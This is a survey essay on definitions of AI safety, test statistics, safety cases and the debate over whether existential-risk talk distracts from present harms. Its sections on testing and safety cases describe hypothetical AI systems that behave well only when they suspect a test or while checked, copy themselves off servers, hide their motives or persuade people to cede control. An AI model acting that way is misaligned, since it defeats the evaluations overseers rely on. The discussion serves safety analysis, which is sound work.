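People who work on AI define safety in different ways. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants' definitions fell into three groups. Some meant that a system stays out of bad states, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Some meant that it withstands deliberate attack, and others that people can understand it well enough to feel safe with it.

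*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) stays close to engineering usage, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". "Use" matters because the same model might be safe when it advises a grid engineer and unsafe when it operates the switches. "Unacceptable" makes safety partly a social question. Technical analysis can estimate how many outages to expect, but Habli wants the people who would lose power, or representatives they trust, to help decide how many are tolerable. He also thinks that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so anyone who claims it should say how confident they are and why.

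*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, holds more strictly that a safety claim covers every foreseen state of a system and its surroundings. Its goal is to eliminate losses, whereas Habli would keep the risk of them tolerable. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and even a long record without losses doesn't prove it. The claim also has to cover the whole arrangement of machines and people, because a component's safety depends on the context in which it is used.

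Two other recent papers object to treating alignment or security as safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment does not guarantee safety, because a system can do just what its designers intended and still be dangerous. For example, a delivery drone might hit someone while meeting its target of arriving within ten minutes, so it would need a separate requirement not to hit anyone. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that much of what is called safety in companies' frameworks and AI laws is really security, because they check whether a model stays within limits set by its developer. A company could fully satisfy such a framework while the system as a whole remained unsafe. The British government made the change of emphasis from safety to security explicit in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

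Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, follows Yudkowsky in calling an advanced general AI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is far looser than those used in bridge engineering, since an AI exactly at the limit would kill over half a billion people on average.

Soares does not think such a result would be good enough. He thinks present methods make disaster nearly certain, and that almost all the difficulty is in reducing its probability to 50 per cent, after which reducing it further would be comparatively easy. He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, someone can run it about 13,500 times, take the majority answer, and be right 99 per cent of the time. Nobody can rerun a deployment that has killed a billion people,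 so the comparison helps only if designers can make the equivalent improvement before deployment.

Soares also requires the machine to be powerful enough to end the danger from other advanced AI. Without that condition, a machine that did nothing would pass.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats usefulness as a separate goal from safety. He defines safety as avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. His other goal is for people to have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He calls achieving both goals victory, and achieving safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

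People might achieve both without building superintelligent agents, for instance by using narrower systems. Carlsmith calls this avoiding the alignment problem. In his terms, they would be handling the problem if they built such agents but could safely use them only for limited work such as mathematics, and solving it if they could safely use the agents' main abilities.

Even solving the alignment problem is a modest achievement by Carlsmith's definition. The solution doesn't have to last for ever, work for more powerful machines or keep up with reckless competitors, so one company could solve the problem shortly before another company's machine took over. He sets the bar there because a safe superintelligence could help people with the harder tasks. He also doesn't count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, although he warns that it would make any later rebellion more effective.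 Chin and colleagues define loss of control more widely than Carlsmith does, so only their definition covers a city that has forgotten how to run its grid.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition of AI safety that covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. This defines a field, not a property of machines. They contrast it with two narrower conceptions, one that restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

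They argue that the narrower conceptions separate work that belongs together. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. The engineering conception would exclude theoretical work such as Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, which few people would leave out of AI safety. Their own definition also excludes some work, on whether anyone has the right to wield the power that AI gives them and on using AI to help people flourish, unless that work also aims to reduce harm.

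Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a broad field would prevent more harm, because it would judge every project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. Research on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but could still be chosen on merit, though they suspect it would not be. This argument is nearly true by definition, since a field that always supports the most effective work will do better than one that restricts its choice. But it is hard to know which work is most effective. Funders can measure whether a new method makes a chatbot less abusive, but they have no comparable measure for preventing something that has never happened. A separate budget might protect such work from always losing to projects with measurable results.

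### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, ask how "safe" came to cover so much. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning later expanded vertically to milder behaviour, such as unintended or isolated acts, and horizontally to new settings, such as offices and the internet.

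Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a system is commonly considered safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice such as biased hiring software. It has also crept vertically, from death, injury and severe psychological damage to milder harms such as lower moods and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. They think the technology itself is one cause of this creep, because older systems could not converse with millions of lonely people.

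They do not say whether this is progress. A broader concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have considered. But it has divided researchers and may leave the word "safety" with little meaning. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the official declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the American agency for workplace safety responsible for discrimination and redundancies too. Fearnley and Habli also cite a worry about "safetywashing", in which companies present general improvements in a model as advances in safety.

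Whether the concept has widened as Fearnley and Habli describe depends on where its history begins. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people have understood AI safety in terms of catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the concern with existential risk back to Wiener and the early days of cybernetics. By that account, existential risk was the original subject, and concern about biased hiring software came later. Treating human extinction as a new kind of harm is also odd, since it is harm to human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli make a stronger point when they note that existential risk includes people surviving but losing the ability to shape their future.

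Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a shared term that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. He compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a Californian bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. The widening of the term looks like progress for deciding what to study, because unfamiliar kinds of harm are still real. But it is a drawback for certifying a machine, because the public learns very little from the word "safe" unless the certificate lists the harms and the level of risk.

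### One machine judged by each definition

Imagine a superintelligence that has run a country's power, hospitals and food supply for twenty years. It has obeyed every order and never failed a test. Nobody remembers how to do its work, and many people would die if it stopped.

| Definition | Is the machine safe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Varshney | Not shown to be | Tests have reduced the known risk, but nobody knows how it would behave in conditions they have not tried |
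| Habli | It depends on the people affected | They might accept the danger of a breakdown in return for the benefits, if someone asks them |
| *Unsafe at any AUC* | No | Anyone can foresee a breakdown, and the country could not avoid terrible losses |
| Soares | Yes, if the chance of it killing over a billion people is at most 50 per cent | Dependence matters only if it could lead to deaths on that scale |
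| Carlsmith | So far | People gave the machine its role willingly and still have its benefits, but it could yet go rogue |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | No verdict | They define a field, which would include research on reducing the harm from this dependence |

The machine's obedience does very little to show whether it is safe under these definitions. Obedience matters most to Carlsmith, but even he would need to know whether it was sincere. The definitions differ mainly over the country's dependence on the machine, which some count as a danger in itself and others ignore until it leads to disaster. Most also require estimating what the machine will do next, and the obvious evidence for that is its perfect test record.

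### What a perfect test record is worth

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

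Doctors use this rule too. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, and said it holds when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death is below about 3 per cent.

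*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57 per cent. Even after 2,100 harmless answers, on the largest set the paper reviewed, the rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. A model that answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully has a 73 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers on a set of 313.

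| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Testers can save time by running many copies of a system at once, but the most informative trials of a superintelligence would be long. If each trial were a month-long project, 10,000 copies would need 25 years to complete three million. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 4.7 million. If the engineers then repaired the fault, they would have a different system with no test record.

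One serious mistake per million decisions may also be too high a rate. If the grid AI made ten million decisions a day, it would make ten serious mistakes daily. The NASA paper concluded that no statistical method can in practice establish the reliability of life-critical software, because doing so would take far too much testing.

All these figures, including the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate, assume that trials resemble real use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this assumption could fail, some of which involve no deceit. A system's preferences might drift over months of use when the tests lasted only hours. A system that tries to please its assessors might do honest work only while they can check it. The public may also put far more effort into misusing a system than the testers did.

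The worst case, which Bostrom feared, is a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A system that recognised every trial but would cause a disaster at every real opportunity would pass three million trials. The testers would then calculate a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate was 100 per cent. More trials of the same kind would make them more confident in this wrong estimate.

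Disguising the tests helps somewhat. If the system mistakes a fraction *d* of the trials for real use and behaves accordingly, it fails a trial with probability *d* × *p*, where *p* is now its failure rate in deployment. The upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*dn*). If the system is fooled in one trial in a hundred, three million trials give a bound of one in 10,000. But the testers have to know *d*, and they can't infer it from a perfect record, because a system that is never fooled produces the same record as one that is always good. Some opportunities also can't be faked convincingly, such as actual control of a country's power, hospitals and food.

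### Safety cases

Because tests alone prove little, safety engineers combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

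Clymer and colleagues set out how a developer could write a safety case for advanced AI. The developer describes the whole system, including the people and other software around it, and lists the outcomes it must never cause, such as an AI copying itself out of the company's servers. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that the model cannot be stolen. Finally, it divides the system into parts and estimates the danger from each part alone and from all of them acting together.

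If each of *n* copies had an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million copies, each with a one in a million chance, that is about 63 per cent. Clymer and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because a developer that caught one attempt could withdraw every copy. A catastrophe would then require an attempt to succeed before the developer caught one. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding and a 90 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that a success comes first is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 per cent. They warn that attempts are not independent, since a machine that fails without being noticed may learn from the failure.

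They describe four kinds of argument that a case can use:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not do so under the restrictions in place, such as monitoring and isolation.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on the models' inability to cause serious harm, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 still gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason for thinking the risk low. Almost by definition, this argument cannot apply to a superintelligence. An argument from control requires testers to find the machine's best strategies and show that those strategies fail, but people cannot be confident of finding the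 best strategies of something far cleverer than they are.

The argument from trustworthiness has to show that the machine isn't behaving well only until it has a chance to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think developers might be able to show this for moderately capable systems, provided that the systems' work in deployment is not too different from their work in testing. For a superintelligence the two would be very different, because testers can assess only tasks that people understand, and people would want to use it for tasks they don't. One way around this is to examine the machine's internal workings to find out what it believes about its actions, but when Clymer and colleagues wrote, nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs.

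The remaining argument is deference, which means relying on AI judgement about whether a system is safe. It has the same circularity as Good's hope for a machine "docile enough" to explain how to control it, because people would already have to trust the machine to rely on its answer. Clymer and colleagues try to avoid this by taking small steps. People check a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help check a slightly better one, and so on, so that no step is too large to verify. If each of twenty steps has a 99 per cent chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that all of them do is about 82 per cent. A safety case would therefore need much stronger evidence for each step, or a way to detect earlier mistakes. Clymer and colleagues say that none of the arguments they examined is at once practical, strong and able to cover very powerful systems.

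Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In aviation, people trust an aircraft because its makers took careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model and argue that nobody has found anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to begin before training, with questions such as whether to use a design whose reasoning people cannot read, and to continue until the system is retired. Otherwise a safety case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided to do.

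This criticism is especially strong for a superintelligence, which might be dangerous before anyone had decided to release it. AI developers also understand what they build less well than aircraft designers do. Aircraft designers know the properties of their metal and can calculate when a wing will break, whereas developers of today's models choose the training data and method without being able to predict in detail what the model will do. A careful history of their decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a wing.

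Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after deployment and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Auditors could not realistically do this if the machine that runs a country's power, hospitals and food had become too essential to shut down. Its safety case would have to show that people could keep those services going without it, and they would need to test this while they still had the skills to do so.

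## Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms? (2023–2026)

Safety cases, long trials and outside audits need money, skilled people and political attention. Some critics think these resources would do more good if used to address harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk from AI takes attention or resources away from present harms.

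### The extinction statement and its critics

Experts were already complaining that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms before the issue became a public dispute. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), one said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it.

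Critics responded within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the talk of extinction a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru described it as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. The journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

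*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main objections in the editorial. The first is that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build it. In this view, the race brings investment to technology companies, weakens calls to regulate them and makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. The second is that a small group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the discussion of what the risks are and how to regulate them.

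Other critics have also examined who benefits from talk of superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies use talk of existential risk to appear concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harms they already cause. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting a godlike machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly contrasts rich countries' concern for future suffering with their ignorance of "actual suffering" elsewhere. It cites, for example, misinformation that was circulating in Kenya before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" itself has been a marketing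 term since 1956, when researchers needed a label for a grant proposal that covered several unrelated problems.

These critics are right that a company can profit from describing its product as almost too powerful to control. But people in the industry have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said in 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time. Their companies could gain if governments worried less about future models. If a financial interest is a reason to distrust the warnings, it is also a reason to distrust some of the people who dismiss them. We can't judge how likely extinction is from the financial interests of either group.

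In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) objected that *Nature* had ignored a basic rule of risk management. Under that rule, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he thinks the acceptable risk of human extinction should be no higher than that. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is 500,000 times the aviation risk.

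People who dismiss the risk therefore have a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. They would have to show that the risk is close to zero, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to do so. We can use his rule to judge when a risk is too serious to ignore, but not to decide how a government should divide its budget. That depends on how much the next million pounds would reduce each risk, which nobody can calculate for a superintelligence.

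### The argument premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it in a form that people can test:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
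2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

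| Supposed effect | Is it happening? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy | Partly. Academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement | Probably not. Executives in tobacco and energy had similar influence and usually played risks down | It could, but companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation |
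| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence. Google publicly apologised for biased images and withdrew the tool | Probably not. OpenAI allegedly used staff agreements to discourage reports to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Doubtful. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

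They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about present harms might work on removing bias from its training data, which would do little to prevent a takeover. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he also has a stake in the dispute.

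Most of their evidence is single examples. The governor's veto shows that he was not preoccupied with catastrophe, but it doesn't show what else California's legislators might have done with the time they spent on the bill. The reconstruction also makes the distraction argument depend on claims about hype, executives and politicians' priorities. A simpler version starts from the fact that nobody can attend to everything, and it needs none of those claims.

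### Limited time and attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority must divert attention and resources from other problems, such as the effect of AI on workers, cybersecurity and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can become preoccupied with one subject.

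They also point out that rules written for a superintelligence may be wrong for present problems. A government that feared a rogue machine might stop companies from publishing their models and training data. This could make it harder for outsiders to find faults in those models and for small companies to compete with large ones. More time and money would not remove this conflict between controlling a superintelligence and reducing present harms.

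Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify almost anything. But the case for prioritising extinction risk doesn't need an infinite loss. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which can be compared with the toll from other dangers. The main disagreement is over whether the chance is anywhere near one in a thousand.

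They think it is much smaller, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines could do everything from mining to building chip factories, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. They don't want research on existential risk to stop. They accept that some of it, such as detecting manipulation, brings benefits now, and that talk of rogue machines at least gets politicians interested in AI safety.

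Some work may reduce both present harms and existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm existing AI systems do to politics and society could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news source would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. If so, time spent countering false information isn't necessarily time taken from work on existential risk. How far the two kinds of work overlap is a practical question, and the answer may differ for public attention, money and laws.

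### Experiments on public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

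The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

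Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harms.

The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

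| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
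| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently lower people's ratings of immediate harms. Six of the seven ratings in the table rose, although only the 0.18-point rise in the first experiment was statistically significant after correction. The seventh, the rating of impact in the second experiment, fell, but the drop narrowly missed significance.

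The fall of 0.42 points is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have appeared significant by chance before correction for multiple tests, even if no headline had any effect. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. The range calculated from its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible.

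People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the mixed results better.

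Asking people about job losses or biased decisions makes them think about those harms, whatever they have just read. Outside an experiment, distraction would mostly mean never getting round to thinking about them, so these experiments could miss it. They also measured opinions soon after people read five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

The experiments also cannot show what happens to budgets or laws. A minister might worry about biased software as much as ever and still give the only available slot in the legislative timetable to a bill on catastrophic risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

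### Money and lawmaking

Swoboda and colleagues draw much of their evidence about institutions from an analysis that an AI governance researcher posted on an online forum in late 2023. The researcher, who admitted to being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics, looked at laws and policies, internet searches, social media followers, charitable funding and the history of environmentalism.

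The main evidence that talk of extinction had not distracted policymakers from present harms was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses although extinction had been in the news for months. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is counter-evidence, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms.

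Searches for prominent critics and their organisations held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. The researcher used a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in other topics changed with interest in existential risk. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by the same amount. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Several critics, including Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

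Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders, kept making large grants to organisations doing this work, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million between them. The comparison with environmentalism was less conclusive. Climate change gets much of the attention even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. However, rich countries had largely dealt with their worst air pollution before they took up climate change, so one concern did not clearly displace the other.

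The researcher described each kind of evidence as weak by itself, and even together they can't rule out that talk of extinction diverts money from work on present harms. Suppose funding for that work rises from £100 million to £120 million, but would have risen to £150 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. The talk has then diverted £30 million, even though the total grew. Growing totals don't show what funders would otherwise have done, so someone would have to estimate that separately. Grants can also take months to arrange, so figures from 2023 would miss a slower change in funders' priorities.

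The evidence rules out the most extreme version of the argument, that talk of extinction quickly pushes everything else off the agenda. Some legislators have deliberately resisted such a shift. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

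The forum researcher ended by doubting that the question was worth so much argument, because people who agreed on how large each risk was would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. This seems to explain the dispute, but funders and legislators have to divide their resources while people still disagree.

### Which warnings move people

Some people who want governments to act on existential risk have concluded that they should talk about other subjects instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, and want public pressure for rules that would reduce AI's risks, including the risk of extinction.

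They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last with most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political issue. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

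This method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them without measuring how persuasive each would be on its own. Even the lowest-ranked of the 18 might persuade some people to act. The test also recorded only what people found compelling, and signing a real petition takes more effort. With only three messages on each theme, one badly written message can lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health.

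Polls from 2025 suggest that many people were concerned about existential risk despite its low score. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI. In a survey of five countries that June, 57 per cent were worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. But people in the same survey ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, so their worries may not affect how they vote.

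Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This is almost the reverse of the distraction argument, because they see present harms as a way to draw attention to existential risk. But a law passed to protect children from chatbots may do nothing to make a superintelligence easier to stop, and voters satisfied with it may not demand further laws.

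### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 some writers were worried about the consequences of dismissing superintelligence. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. If he is right, people who regard superintelligence as hype may also have less say in how governments deal with present harms, since the same laws and agencies often cover both.

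Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks disputes about AI can themselves be a distraction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *Time* on 3 October, Irving (2026) writes that there is about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several fundamental disagreements about AI, which he expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants people to act despite the uncertainty, and calls for a pause in AI development.

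Waiting for more evidence helps only if it arrives while people can still act on it. This is where Irving disagrees most sharply with Richards and colleagues, who expect clear warning signs long before machines could do without people. Each may be right about a different kind of warning. Anyone can see whether robots run the mines and chip factories, but a machine's motives are much harder to detect, especially if it has reason to hide them. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence might persuade people to give it what it needs, so the safest time to intervene is before anyone builds one.

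But unsettled disagreements do not by themselves justify a figure of 50 per cent. Someone who knows just as little could say 5 per cent, and by Price's rule even that would be far too high to ignore. Irving's case for acting early still holds at a much lower estimate, but the case for a measure as drastic as a pause weakens as the estimate falls.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a different way to resolve the dispute. In November they announced a research organisation called STABL and described its outlook with a two-axis chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

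Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company leaders in the quadrant of people who take the technology seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics are there too, because they see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite quadrant want to protect existing institutions and make the technology fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues themselves take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think too few people do.

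Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where an enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials would still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, but then ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason to take such bottlenecks seriously, which is that a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

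Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one. They call societal resilience the most neglected and want it to become central. A resilient society can absorb a failure or an attack and keep working. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better prepared for a criminal gang, a faulty update or an AI that misbehaves. Its managers can justify the expense without deciding which of these is most likely, so people on both sides of the distraction dispute could support this kind of preparation.

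Resilience would do little about some of the harms that worry each side. Paper records don't help an applicant rejected by a biased program, and a hostile superintelligence could look for whatever the hospital had failed to prepare for. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which would allow time to build these defences. If Irving is right that only two to ten years remain, much of that work would have to begin before anyone knew which failures to prepare for.

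## Can safeguards, or talk about them, make matters worse? (2024–2026)

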